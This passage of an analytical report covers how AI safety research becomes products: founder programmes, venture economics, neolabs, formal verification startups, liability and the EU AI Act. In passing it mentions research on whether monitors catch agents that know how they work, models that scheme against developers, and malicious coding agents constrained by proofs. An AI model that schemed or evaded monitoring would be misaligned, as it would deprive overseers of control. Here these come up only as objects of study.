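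Conjecture deliberately changed strategy in 2023 by moving to Cognitive Emulation. The proposal describes what Conjecture intended to build, so it does not show whether the design later worked or found buyers. The move differs from Goodfire's withdrawal of Ember, which removed a product that customers had already used.

Funding is a particularly poor way to judge the method. Singh cites an Economist report that 29 new AI research laboratories had raised $23 billion over two years, although fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. One of them, Safe Superintelligence, raised $1 billion within four months of its launch, nearly 1,400 times as much as Aligned AI's 2023 round. Its founder, Ilya Sutskever, had been OpenAI's chief scientist, which probably explains much of the difference.

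The distinction also affects what others can do if a company stops. Ought published its experiments in enough detail for another group to continue them. If Aligned AI closed without releasing ACE, a working method could be lost, and a later researcher would not know whether to try again. A patent could help by letting the company publish the algorithm and still charge businesses to use it.

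## Founder programmes and investors: how researchers become company founders

Aligned AI and Conjecture each started with an idea about alignment and had to work out later who would pay for it. Founder programmes try to get researchers to ask that question sooner, and investors fund them to act on the answer. Both the programmes and the investors attach conditions that affect what the research turns into.

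### What the programmes offer

Founder programmes differ mainly in how early they take people and what they expect them to build. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, has held its Incubator Week at least three times. A week is long enough for a researcher to describe an idea to a few possible customers and perhaps meet a co-founder, but too short to build much. Catalyze Impact helps people start AI safety organisations, which can be nonprofits. According to Luthien, an AI safety organisation, Seldon Lab's second batch ran in San Francisco from January to April 2026 and required participants to have a for-profit structure.

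Entrepreneur First is a general programme for technical founders. It admits individuals before they have a company, helps them find a co-founder and invests in some of the resulting teams. Apart, a research organisation that forms new teams through hackathons and fellowships, mentions in *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* that it has worked with Entrepreneur First on AI security hackathons.

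An alignment researcher in a general founder programme meets people who know how to sell software, but probably few who can tell whether a deception detector works. In a specialised programme, the participants already worry about the same risks, so they may mistake one another's enthusiasm for customer demand.

BlueDot traces at least four startups to its AGI Strategy course, but that count doesn't show how many of the founders would have started a company anyway. A programme could find out more by following the applicants it nearly admitted. If 8 of its 20 participants had a working company two years later, and so did 6 of the 20 best applicants it turned away, the programme might deserve credit for two companies instead of eight. With such small groups, even that difference could easily be due to chance. The programme would also need to record whether customers regularly used an alignment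 method, because a founder's company can succeed by selling something else.

### How Luthien became a company

Luthien began as a nonprofit and gave two main reasons for becoming a public benefit corporation. The first was speed. Seldon Lab would not take a nonprofit, and Luthien found that grant cycles moved more slowly than the market it wanted to influence. It was also waiting for the US tax authorities to decide whether donors could deduct their gifts. The second was that businesses were rapidly adopting coding agents, and Luthien wanted to get products to them as soon as possible.

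A small organisation can run out of money while it waits for a grant. If two founders have $100,000 and spend $20,000 a month, their money will last five months, so a funder who takes six months to decide will be too late. An existing charity could have received donations on Luthien's behalf, which would have helped with the tax problem but would not have got Luthien into Seldon Lab.

Luthien's conversion was simpler than Apollo's or Ought's. When Luthien's founders incorporated, they signed agreements assigning their intellectual property directly to the new company, so the nonprofit had none of it to sell and didn't need a valuation. Luthien contacted everyone who had supported the nonprofit and dealt with the remaining grant money case by case, because donors to a charity have not necessarily agreed to fund a private company.

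Luthien might have become a company without Seldon Lab, since the market was moving quickly, but the programme set a deadline. A requirement about legal form also affects what a team works on. For example, two researchers might have to choose between spending 18 months testing whether monitors still catch an AI agent that knows how they work and spending three months building a tool that stops coding agents from running dangerous commands. A funder of research might prefer the first project. In a four-month programme for companies, the researchers would almost certainly choose the second, because they could show it to customers before the programme ended. The drift that Hobbhahn described would begin this way, even if they intended to return to the experiment later.

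Programmes and investors that take shares also reduce the founders' control. Apart advises founders of commercial safety companies to take investment late, negotiate terms strongly in their own favour, and remember that investors invest for profit. It also warns against expanding before the company has found a reliable market, and suggests $1 million in annual recurring revenue as a sign that it has.

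Suppose a programme takes 7% of a company and new investors get 20% of it in each later funding round. Ignoring shares for employees, the founders own about 60% after two rounds and 48% after three, so with one vote per share they would lose their majority in the third round. With seven votes per share, as at Luthien, they would still have about 86% of the votes then. Luthien's founders can therefore take money earlier than Apart recommends with less risk of losing control. Both have also signed pledges to the mission, though these depend on someone being willing and able to enforce them.

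### Why a fund needs a very large company

Juniper Ventures, Lionheart Ventures and 50Y are venture firms with an interest in AI safety. They may know enough to question a technical claim, which an ordinary venture firm might not, and they are less likely to object to protections for a startup's mission. 50Y, for example, led Apollo's seed round even though Apollo reserved board seats for directors who can put the mission first.

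A venture fund usually manages other people's money and has to produce a return for them. For example, a $100 million fund might invest in 25 companies, aiming to return $300 million, and own 10% of each company by the time it is sold. If 15 companies fail and eight sell for $50 million each, the fund receives $40 million. The other two must sell for an average of $1.3 billion to bring in the remaining $260 million.

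An excellent safety company might sell a testing tool to 200 AI developers for $100,000 a year each, which gives it $20 million in annual revenue. If a buyer would pay ten times its revenue, the company is worth $200 million, about the same as Gray Swan after its last funding round. Its founders would be rich, but the fund would get only $20 million. To reach $1.3 billion at the same price and multiple, the company would need 1,300 customers, and there may not be that many organisations that seriously need the tool. The investor therefore has a reason to ask whether the company could sell a version to every business that uses AI.

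This rules out some ideas even when the investor cares about safety as much as the founders do. One example is a tool that only five frontier developers need, however much harm it might prevent. Philanthropists can fund such ideas. Wealthy individuals who invest their own money can too, because they can accept a smaller return if they think the work is important.

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, is probably the best-known investor of this kind. In November 2026 his firm Metaplanet and another investor, Frachtis, backed Sequent, a London startup that raised $2.2 million (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*). Sequent's tool, Alan, searches for mathematical proofs that software obeys its safety rules. With a small round like this, more outcomes count as a success, since someone who invests at a $10 million valuation can make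 ten times their money if the company sells for $100 million.

Speed matters to venture funds as well. Leonis Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm, argues that funds moved away from research-based industries in the 2010s because software suited them better. According to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese edition of the firm's report, a software company could find a market with a few million dollars and get useful feedback within months. Companies built on new science often needed hundreds of millions of dollars and several years to find out whether their central idea worked. Leonis thinks large AI models changed this, because a laboratory that makes a breakthrough can have paying customers within months.

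### Money without products

Investors have responded by funding "neolabs", new companies that do long-term AI research before they have much to sell. The Economist counted 29, which had together raised $23 billion. At most ten had a commercial product. Singh adds that only slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration.

Other counts are larger. Radical Ventures' *the rise of the neolab* reports more than 40 companies and $40 billion over three years, while Leonis counted 119 companies, most of them without revenue, that had raised $94.3 billion since 2024. The investors probably define a neolab differently, and Leonis includes companies working on robotics and scientific research. All of these counts cover AI in general, so they don't show how much money went to alignment.

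For example, Ben Spector started Flapping Airplanes around a new idea for training AI models. He took leave from his PhD at Stanford in September 2025, and by the end of January 2026 the company had raised $180 million at a $1.5 billion valuation. When he approached investors, Spector had no product idea and no plans to make money soon, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*.

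When a neolab has no product, investors need another way to set a price. Leonis compares neolabs with biotechnology companies, which also spend years on research before they earn anything. But investors can revalue a biotechnology company after each phase of a clinical trial, and a regulator eventually decides whether the drug can go on sale. Neolabs have no such recognised milestones, so investors look at who founded the company, who has agreed to join and who else wants to invest. Leonis found that strong demand in one funding round could itself become a reason to raise the price in the next.

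Many of these companies are less than two years old, and some do not intend to sell anything soon, so the lack of a product is not evidence that their research has failed. Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $8 billion, describes its only product as "a safe superintelligence", so it is unlikely to sell early versions. But the figures show that a company can become very valuable before anyone outside it has used its research. Companies can therefore receive investment years before any knowledge transfer takes place, or without it ever taking place.

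Mint reports that the neolabs' recruiting is also drawing promising students away from academia. If the companies publish little, other researchers may not benefit from those students' work for a long time.

### Proofs about software

Some academics who raised money in autumn 2026 had a clearer idea of what they would sell. Clark Barrett of Stanford and Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore founded &Truth early that year with Chris Hsu, who had run the investment firm Kilometre Capital. On October 29 the company announced $70 million in seed funding. It is a public benefit corporation with headquarters in Palo Alto and Singapore.

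&Truth works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. For example, an engineer might specify that an insurance company's payment software must never pay more than the limit in the customer's policy. Ordinary testing would check the payments for a few thousand claims, while a proof covers every possible claim, including combinations that nobody thought to test. The engineer writes the specification in a formal language, a person or an AI system writes the proof, and a small program checks that each step follows from the ones before. The customer doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, because anyone can rerun the checker.

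Experts can verify software by hand, but it takes years, according to Metz in *Cyber Defence*. &Truth believes AI can remove most of this work. It is building on Lean, an open-source language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and on CSLib, a related library for computer science. It claims that AI already makes verification at least 100 times faster, and that its own automation makes it another 100 times faster. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* warns that nobody has independently confirmed these figures.

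A presentation by Lean (2026) describes how Sergey used Anthropic's Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that handle digital assets. The borrow checker rejects programs that might use the same data in conflicting ways. The work took 27 working days, about four or five times faster than the estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey still had to devise the new strategies.

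The other example shows a much larger gain. A researcher at an American university and her colleagues built an AI tool that verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day, for less than $500. A similar task had previously taken three specialists five months. If they worked full-time, the tool was about 200 times faster in elapsed time, not counting the time spent building it. Inc. Russia reports that the researcher joined &Truth in August. The difference between the two results suggests that the gain depends heavily on the task, so a company planning to use verification should probably ask for a trial on its own code.

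A faster proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong. The insurer's program could follow its rule perfectly and still send every payment to the wrong person. Kim (2026) explains in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* that a proof does not show that the requirements cover everything users need. &Truth plans a "specification factory" that turns business requirements into formal ones. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that automating this step could give developers a false sense of security. They seem right, because the proof checker can't find mistakes in the specification, so somebody at the insurer would still have to read it and notice what was missing.

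Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, raises another objection. Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, then found more flaws in the verified code with its own tests. Wilson has a commercial interest in saying so, but his experience is a good reason to keep testing code after verifying it.

All of this concerns ordinary software, including code written by an AI system, and proves nothing about that system's aims. Still, an insurer could let a coding agent change its payment software with less worry if it accepted only changes that came with a valid proof. Even a careless or malicious agent could not then make the program pay out more than the policy limit, as long as the specification and the checker were correct.

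&Truth has some clear advantages for knowledge transfer. It brings together people who know the tools unusually well, and they can keep their ties to the research community. Sebastian Ullrich, who helped design the current version of Lean, joined as "Chief Lean Officer" but kept his role at the nonprofit that develops the language (Ullrich, 2026). Barrett is on CSLib's steering committee. The company also plans to open-source its basic libraries, so other startups could use them.

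These ties also create a risk that the people who decide what goes into Lean, a shared public tool, will favour the features &Truth needs. Lean's other users can watch for this more easily than outsiders could with Gray Swan and OpenAI, because the software and the changes to it are public.

&Truth had announced no product, price or customer by the end of October, and said only that its funding came from leaders in AI safety and venture capital. Its investors were therefore backing the founders' record and a promising research result. Logos Research, a spin-out from Imperial College London, is starting with a narrower aim. According to Silverman's *Logos Research plans to make AI reasoning trustworthy in high-stakes environments*, the company wants to make AI-written code reliable enough for uses such as algorithmic trading. A trading firm can lose a great deal of money through one mistake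 in its code, so it has an obvious reason to pay for more reliable code.

### Why Sampura Research chose to be a nonprofit

Rishub Jain also left a large company in 2026, but to start a nonprofit. He had joined Google DeepMind's safety team in 2023 and studied how people and AI systems could work together to find vulnerabilities. In a 2024 paper, he and his colleagues found that the combination did only modestly better than AI alone. Some of the team were discouraged, but Jain thought they had barely begun. He moved off the team and continued the work in his spare time, paying for some of the computing himself.

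He left DeepMind in May 2026 and considered working alone. He asked Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, for a small grant to cover research expenses, and it encouraged him to propose something more ambitious. He founded Sampura Research with Joshua Jacob, another former Google employee, and it has since raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged, according to NDTV Profit.

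Sampura is building a "judge" that combines human and AI reviewers. For example, the AI could do most of the checking and ask a person when it is unsure. Jain and Jacob plan to publish a leaderboard that compares their system with AI-only judges and with human reviewers. Like Ought before it, Sampura is working on how people can usefully supervise work that an AI system may do better than they can.

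Jain and Jacob accept that AI might be the best judge of AI. A nonprofit can publish that result and still have done what its funders paid for. The same result would be disastrous for a company that sold human reviewers' time, and its investors might well ask for more experiments before the company announced it. Sampura isn't neutral either, since Jain strongly believes that people should have some oversight of AI, and his organisation will run the leaderboard on which its own system competes. But its funding doesn't depend on persuading customers to buy human review.

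Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, doubts that a general leaderboard is the right test. She points out that doctors don't call a drug safe in general, because researchers test it for a particular illness, dose and type of patient. A judge that catches dangerous code might be poor at noticing bad medical advice. A startup would quickly learn from its paying customers which of these they needed, but Sampura will have to ask.

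Luthien found grants too slow, but at Sampura, Jain's funder urged him to ask for more. His several years of relevant work at DeepMind probably made the funder's decision easier, and a newer researcher could not count on the same response. Coefficient Giving's support covers the next 18 months. If the judge works by then, somebody will have to maintain it and help companies use it, and Sampura may have to choose, as Ought did, between remaining a research organisation and selling the work to a company.

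## Why research agendas and customer demand diverge

Sampura's donors pay for knowledge that anyone can use, while a company that bought Sampura's judge would be paying for fewer mistakes in its own work, a smaller and sometimes different benefit. This difference would keep a lot of alignment research out of products even if researchers wrote clearer papers and startups hired better engineers.

### Who suffers the loss and who buys the tool

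Suppose, using invented figures, that a company runs an AI agent with a 2% chance each year of causing a serious incident. The incident would cost the company $5 million and other people $500 million. A startup offers a tool that cuts the chance to 1%. Each year the tool is worth

1% × $5 million = $50,000 to the company

1% × $500 million = $5 million to everyone else

The total benefit is $5.05 million, but a company that considers only its own losses will pay at most $50,000. If the startup needs $200,000 a year to supply the tool, it can't make the sale, even though the benefit is about 25 times the cost.

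Economists call the $500 million an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. Those people could in principle pay for the tool themselves, but they don't know that the cost will fall on them, and the startup could not protect those who paid without also protecting those who didn't. *Don't default to nonprofit* argues more generally that customers pay only for goods that they can afford and that the company can withhold from non-payers.

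If the incident would instead cost the company $50 million and cost nobody else anything, the same tool would be worth $500,000 to the company and the startup would have a business. This helps explain why Gray Swan and Apollo found security the easiest thing to sell, since a leaked password mostly hurts the company that leaked it. A model that schemes against its developer might hurt almost everyone, and the developer would suffer only a small part of the loss.

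Real customers don't follow the formula exactly. Some care about the people they might harm, and many fear bad publicity, so they count part of other people's losses as their own. Others would pay less than $50,000 because they doubt the tool works.

### Deadlines, novelty and secrecy

Even when a customer would benefit from the research, the benefit may come too late for the startup. Investors in a risky young company might want a return of 20% a year, and at that rate $1 million in ten years is worth about $160,000 today. A startup with 18 months of money left can't wait ten years. A university group can spend several years on a problem that no current product has, and for some alignment problems the only sensible time to start is before any product has them.

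Researchers also get credit for being first. A paper that introduces a new kind of deception detector may attract attention even if it works on only one model and one set of questions. A customer would rather have an older method that gives the same result every day. The work of making a method that reliable, such as finding out why a detector fails on scanned letters, rarely makes an interesting paper.

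Researchers and companies can also conflict over publication. Researchers get little credit for results they keep secret, but a company that publishes may lose its advantage over a competitor. For example, Aligned AI kept its algorithm private, which prevented other researchers from building on it. A researcher may also want to publish a failure that a customer wants to keep private.

The gap between future systems and today's products may be closing. Until recently, businesses had little reason to care whether a model would deceive the people testing it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gave companies that run agents a much better reason, and researchers who had studied such behaviour for years then had something to sell. But nobody could have timed a startup to the break-in, and the researchers needed other funding until then.

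### Research that nobody uses

Customer demand is a poor guide to what matters, but so are some of the rewards within research. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* quotes Dave Orr's view that nonprofits can easily do work that sounds good to funders but has no effect on the real world. Funders typically decide once a year and find results hard to measure, so a group may not learn for a long time that its work has no effect. Something similar can happen in universities, where reviewers don't have to use the methods they review.

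One possible distortion in research agendas is the shortage of studies that involve people. A startup needs such studies to learn whether its product helps users make better decisions, but researchers more often use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions that a computer can usually score. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) examined this shortage by surveying 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewing 17 of them.

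Cost is a large part of the reason. One interviewee estimated that computational work costs less than $1,000 per paper. The same interviewee described a colleague who wanted to give up large human experiments and return to benchmarks, where a few months would produce a finished result. Another interviewee had designed a $300,000 experiment on how people work with AI but could not run it after losing a grant. Some junior researchers also said their advisers discouraged them from working with human subjects.

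The survey gives less support to the common complaint that researchers choose topics to advance their careers. Respondents rated barriers to human research from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), giving lack of time an average of 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3. They rated effects on their careers and on publication at about 1 each. People may underestimate how much ambition influences them, and Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference and did not ask whether any company used the respondents' work. But researchers in every discipline wanted to do more human studies, so at least part of the mismatch comes from lack of money and time, not lack of interest.

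### What companies and universities publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, then used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words that indicated particular risks, such as "clinician" or "misinformation". When a paper came from several institutions, they divided the credit among them.

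The companies concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with areas that Strauss and colleagues considered high-risk in actual use. Those percentages would be higher if they were calculated from safety papers alone. Companies devoted slightly more of their published research to safety and reliability than universities did, 16% compared with 12%.

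The individual areas are more informative. The last two columns adjust for the fact that the universities published more than twice as many papers.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
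| Medical settings | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

This roughly matches the externality example. Companies studied accuracy at twice the universities' rate, and customers notice when a model invents facts or writes faulty code. Misinformation, which mostly harms people who are not the customer, was studied by companies at about a third of the universities' rate. The numbers are small, though, and the example does not explain why companies also published a lot of alignment research that few customers had asked for. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that the greatest danger comes from future models, and they criticise companies for giving that belief too much weight. An alignment researcher might instead welcome the same papers as a sign that companies are looking beyond their next sale,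 and paper counts can't settle that disagreement.

The mismatch is even clearer for the filters that businesses put around a model. Gray Swan sells one, and many other companies use something similar, yet Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection. They also found little or no published research on how widely or how well companies that rent models through an API add their own safeguards. These companies include most of the startups that might use alignment research. A university group that wants to help them has almost no public information on what they already do. Model developers could find out more, but they have commercial reasons not to publish it.

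The study's keyword search misses some relevant work. It would overlook a paper on hospital patients, for example, if the abstract used none of the chosen words. The collection also leaves out developers' system cards and appears to omit the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues, one of the most influential in the field. The study covers five companies, none of them a startup, and measures only the research they published. Google DeepMind, for example, may be holding back research for competitive reasons.

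### What happens to the research inside companies

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) examined the gap from the companies' side in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on "responsible AI", which includes fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. They searched computer science databases and specialist journals for studies published up to August 2025, checked the papers that those studies cited and the papers that cited them, and kept only studies that had collected evidence from people in industry. They read all 161 without using generative AI and grouped the findings by theme.

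Some research has reached companies. Before 2022, many interviewees had never heard of the free software that researchers and large companies had released for testing whether a model treats groups of people fairly. In studies from 2023 onwards, many interviewees were using such software and adapting it to their products. Companies had also created specialised jobs and made documentation part of some employees' performance targets. Several tools had moved from the "known" stage to the "in regular use" stage.

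However, more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave this work lower priority than building and releasing AI systems. More than 100 reported that the available tools and guidelines were too general for the product at hand. Academic developers often evaluated a tool without checking whether an engineer could fit it into a normal working week. Only 19 studies proposed something for a particular application, industry or stage of development.

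Adopting a tool without knowing enough about it could also do harm. In one study that Deng and colleagues describe, people ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to support a claim that their model was fair. Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity would predict this, because the software was free but the users did not know enough to tell a good result from a meaningless one.

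The review is better at showing which problems exist than how common they are. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies, and only two studies used controlled experiments. If 120 papers mention a lack of support, that doesn't mean three-quarters of companies fail to provide it, because researchers may look for complaints and frustrated employees may be more eager to talk. Most participants worked in the United States, Britain or elsewhere in Europe. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, and all nine had written papers that met the criteria, so they were partly assessing their own field's success. Most of the studies cover older kinds of AI that sort or predict, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how well the findings apply to generative AI.

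### How far this applies to startups

Deng and colleagues cite six studies as evidence that startups find it even harder than large technology companies to support responsible AI work. In one of them, from 2021, Crockett and colleagues found that people in small businesses understood why they should test for bias or explain a model's decisions, but the pressure to survive left them little time to do either.

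The findings about time, money and expertise probably apply more strongly to startups. A large company that assigns two of its 1,000 engineers to safety tests uses 0.2% of its engineering capacity, while a startup that assigns two of its ten engineers uses 20%. The findings about communication between departments matter less at a startup, because the same person may read the paper, write the code and talk to the customer. A small team can also adopt a method in a week without asking a committee.

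Neither study covers startups whose product is safety in much depth. At a bank or an online shop, safety work competes with the product for staff, whereas at Gray Swan it brings in the revenue. Such a company won't neglect safety work in general, but it has a strong reason to neglect the kinds that don't sell. Deng and colleagues found that work on explaining AI decisions gained support within companies when customers visibly asked for it. This is encouraging for a startup if its customers ask for the right safety work, but a serious problem if they don't.

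### The case for selling safety

Supporters of safety startups think these companies can correct the distortions within research. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* summarises BlueDot's argument that revenue is a reality check, because people buy a product only if they want it. AE Studio, a consulting company that also works on alignment, suggests that founders who can't tell whether they are making progress on alignment as a whole should pick a smaller problem and let customers' reactions guide them. Both also argue that companies can attract money that charities can't, and BlueDot adds that companies can get safety methods into far more systems.

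Revenue is good evidence of whether a tool is practical to use, because a paying customer will soon complain if a monitor slows down the product or raises too many false alarms. A researcher with a grant might not discover either problem for years. Revenue is much weaker evidence that a tool prevents rare disasters. In the example, a customer with no tool would have no incident in 98 years out of 100, and one with a working tool would have none in 99. After a year without an incident, a customer with a useless tool would probably be as satisfied as one with a working tool and renew the contract.

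Sales also don't measure benefits to people who aren't customers. Suppose the startup could build a different tool that saved its customer $100,000 a year but didn't benefit anyone else. Customers would pay twice as much for it as for the tool worth $5.05 million overall, so a founder who treated revenue as a measure of value would build the less valuable tool.

The financial argument is stronger, because a nonprofit may depend on a few donors, while a company with many customers can survive losing one. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* gives the example of the FTX Future Fund, which granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months before its collapse in 2022. Venture capital offers less independence than customer revenue, because investors push for very large growth, and a young company may depend on one or two of them as heavily as a charity depends on its donors.

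Distribution is probably the best reason to start a company, but only if the method being distributed reduces harm. Somebody has to adapt the method to each customer's software, answer questions and fix it when the model changes, and academics have little reason to do this for hundreds of businesses. Once Snowflake had built Gray Swan's filter into its platform, customers could turn it on without reading any research.

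### The case against

Kat Woods, who advises people on careers in AI safety, recommends in *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org* that founders try a nonprofit first. She accepts that nonprofits try to please their funders, but says the funders usually want to improve the world too, while customers mostly want to improve their own lives right away. She therefore thinks a company "massively" distorts its founders' incentives, and that extra speed is worthless if the company is going in the wrong direction. This matters more in AI safety than in most fields, because people can easily believe they are helping while making things worse. Woods still thinks a company can be worth trying when the few available funders have said no.

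Her argument about incentives is sound, but it does not show how often companies give in to them. Critics usually cite OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and by 2024 had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. OpenAI is an unusual case because, unlike a company that sells tests or monitors, it needed billions of dollars to train frontier models. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* offers Anthropic as a counterexample because it refused a US government demand to remove safeguards at the risk of losing a $200 million contract, but one decision does not prove much either. Smaller companies would provide the best evidence, but most of them, including Apollo, are too young for anyone to know whether Hobbhahn's warning will come true.

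Even a company that never drifts from safety work may bring dangerous AI closer if that work makes AI products better. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work, however well intended, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He is less worried about a superintelligent AI escaping human control than about the power it would give its users, including the power to create dangerous technologies more easily. That danger would remain even if the AI reliably did what its users intended.

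Preference-based training is the usual test case. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano considered the objection that his method had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous capabilities, but he did not find it persuasive. He thought the method added little to companies' revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that the engineering experience would help with later alignment methods, and that a field that avoided everything useful would be badly prepared to put its ideas into practice.

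Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* uses his essay as an example of a wider argument that advancing AI matters little if others would soon do the same. Conjecture replied that the harm may be much greater than it appears, and that a plausible argument isn't enough to justify the risk. The published experiments don't resolve this. InstructGPT was clearly a better product than GPT-3, but its training included imitation as well as learning from human preferences, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the commercial gain came from each.

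Some supporters of safety startups agree with critics that making AI safer speeds up its adoption. Geoff Ralston, who runs the Safe AI Fund, which invests in such companies, argues in *How profits can drive AI safety* that people fly without worrying because engineers made aircraft safe, and that safety will similarly help businesses adopt AI faster. He welcomes this, whereas Nielsen would presumably see it as part of the problem.

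A safety product's effect on total harm depends on how much it speeds up adoption. If a business runs 100 agents and each has a 2% chance of causing an incident in a year, it should expect two incidents. A monitor that cuts the chance to 1% would reduce that to one if the business keeps 100 agents, but if the business becomes confident enough to run 250, it should expect 2.5. A founder could check for this by asking customers what they would do without the product. This concern is weakest for evaluations that might delay a release, and strongest for methods that improve every product that uses them.

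### Liability, insurance and the law

Governments can change what customers are willing to pay for. The most direct way is liability, which makes a company pay for some of the harm it does to others. In the original example, the company would buy the $200,000 tool if it had to bear just 3% of other people's losses.

| Share of others' losses the company must pay | Most it would pay for the tool each year |
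|---|---|
| None | $50,000 |
| 3% | $200,000 |
| 10% | $550,000 |
| All | $5.05 million |

Some evidence suggests that companies respond to this pressure. According to *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, the chatbot company Character.AI announced new safety features only after families had sued over the deaths of young users. In early 2026 xAI restricted its Grok image generator after California's attorney general began investigating its sexualised images of real people. Both companies had already failed publicly, so these cases don't show how many others acted without a lawsuit. Both cases also involved identifiable victims. A court would find it much harder to assign blame for a gradual loss of control over AI systems, and after a large enough disaster there might be nobody left with the money to pay.

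Liability gives startups in particular less reason to prevent harm, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a tool eliminates a 1% annual chance of a $500 million court judgment, it is worth at most $30,000 a year to the owners of a $3 million company.

Compulsory insurance could solve part of this. Suppose a law requires every company that runs such an agent to have $50 million of cover. The insurer should expect to pay out 2% of that, or $1 million a year, without the tool and $500,000 with it. If the insurer passes on the saving, the customer has a good reason to spend $200,000 on the tool. One drawback is that a startup that could not afford the premium would have to use a safer agent or close, which would help larger competitors.

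The insurer must first know that the tool works. To detect a fall from 2% to 1% reliably, it would need to follow about 2,300 customers with the tool and as many without it for a year. Until it has that data, it has to rely on technical tests, which would create a market for evaluators. Ralston's fund has invested in the AI Underwriting Company, which is developing insurance standards for AI agents. An insurer also relies on its customers having accidents at different times. If 1,000 of them use the same model and one flaw affects them all, it could owe $50 billion at once. Ralston accepts that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to deal with the most serious dangers, such as existential threats from misaligned systems, and he calls for public investment in alignment research.

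Procurement rules can create demand for alignment methods without a new law. Deng and colleagues report that leading companies have started to include responsible AI criteria when they buy software. An insurer could refuse to buy the startup's assistant until it had seen test results showing how often the assistant misleads customers, which would give the startup a commercial reason to learn the method its engineers had given up on. But if ten customers each demanded a different $20,000 test, the startup would have to spend $200,000, so a shared standard would help small suppliers most.

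Rules that require companies to have their systems or procedures audited create demand for evaluators, but not necessarily for good ones, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company creates the required committees and documents without changing what it builds. Regulators could reduce this risk by choosing the auditor or repeating some of the tests.

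The European Union's AI Act combines several of these approaches. It classifies AI as high-risk if it assesses risk or sets prices for individual life and health insurance. A company that develops such a system will have to manage its risks, test it, keep records and make sure people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the company will also have to check that it meets the requirements, although for this use the company can do the check itself. These duties would not normally apply to an assistant that only answers questions about policies, so the law creates demand for only some of the products an insurance startup could build.

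The Act puts more pressure on large companies. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, including startups, the maximum is the lower of the two. An insurer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for a system it had developed itself, while a startup with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. Large companies are therefore more likely customers for a testing tool.

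Deng and colleagues found that companies often prepare for a law before anyone enforces it, so the expected date matters to a startup that sells such tools. The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026. An amendment in July moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For uses such as insurance pricing, the delay is 16 months. A startup that spends $100,000 a month and had counted on the original date would need another $1.6 million to last until customers had to comply.

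The Act sets separate rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must test their models, including with simulated attacks, and reduce any risks that could affect society on a large scale. These requirements are closer to what alignment researchers study, and they give developers a legal reason to pay for work their customers would not request.

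## What the cases have in common and which practices help

Laws and insurance can give companies a reason to want safer AI, but somebody still has to turn a research method into something they can use. The table compares how this happened in the six cases. Aligned AI and Conjecture both started from an alignment proposal, so they count as one case, but they have separate rows because one got further than the other.

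| Case | What moved | Route | Did the inventors move too? | Who paid, and for which immediate problem | What they left behind | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-based training | Method, code and data | Papers, open software, hosted services | Not to most companies that used it | OpenAI's customers, for models that follow instructions | Supervising work that people cannot judge | Regular use, with fewer invented facts in OpenAI's own test |
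| Elicit | Staff, software, the idea of visible steps | Spin-out | Most did | Researchers and companies, to review literature faster | Experiments with human judges | Regular use of the product |
| Gray Swan | Skill at attacking models | Company founded alongside university posts, competitions | They worked in both places | Frontier developers and businesses, to find and block attacks | Using circuit breakers against dishonesty or power-seeking | Regular use of its testing |
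| Goodfire | Interpretability methods and skill | New company, partnerships | Some researchers from the field did | Rakuten, to find personal information in messages, and scientific groups, to study their models | Ember, its general menu of features | Use by a few partners, with fewer hallucinations in Goodfire's own test |
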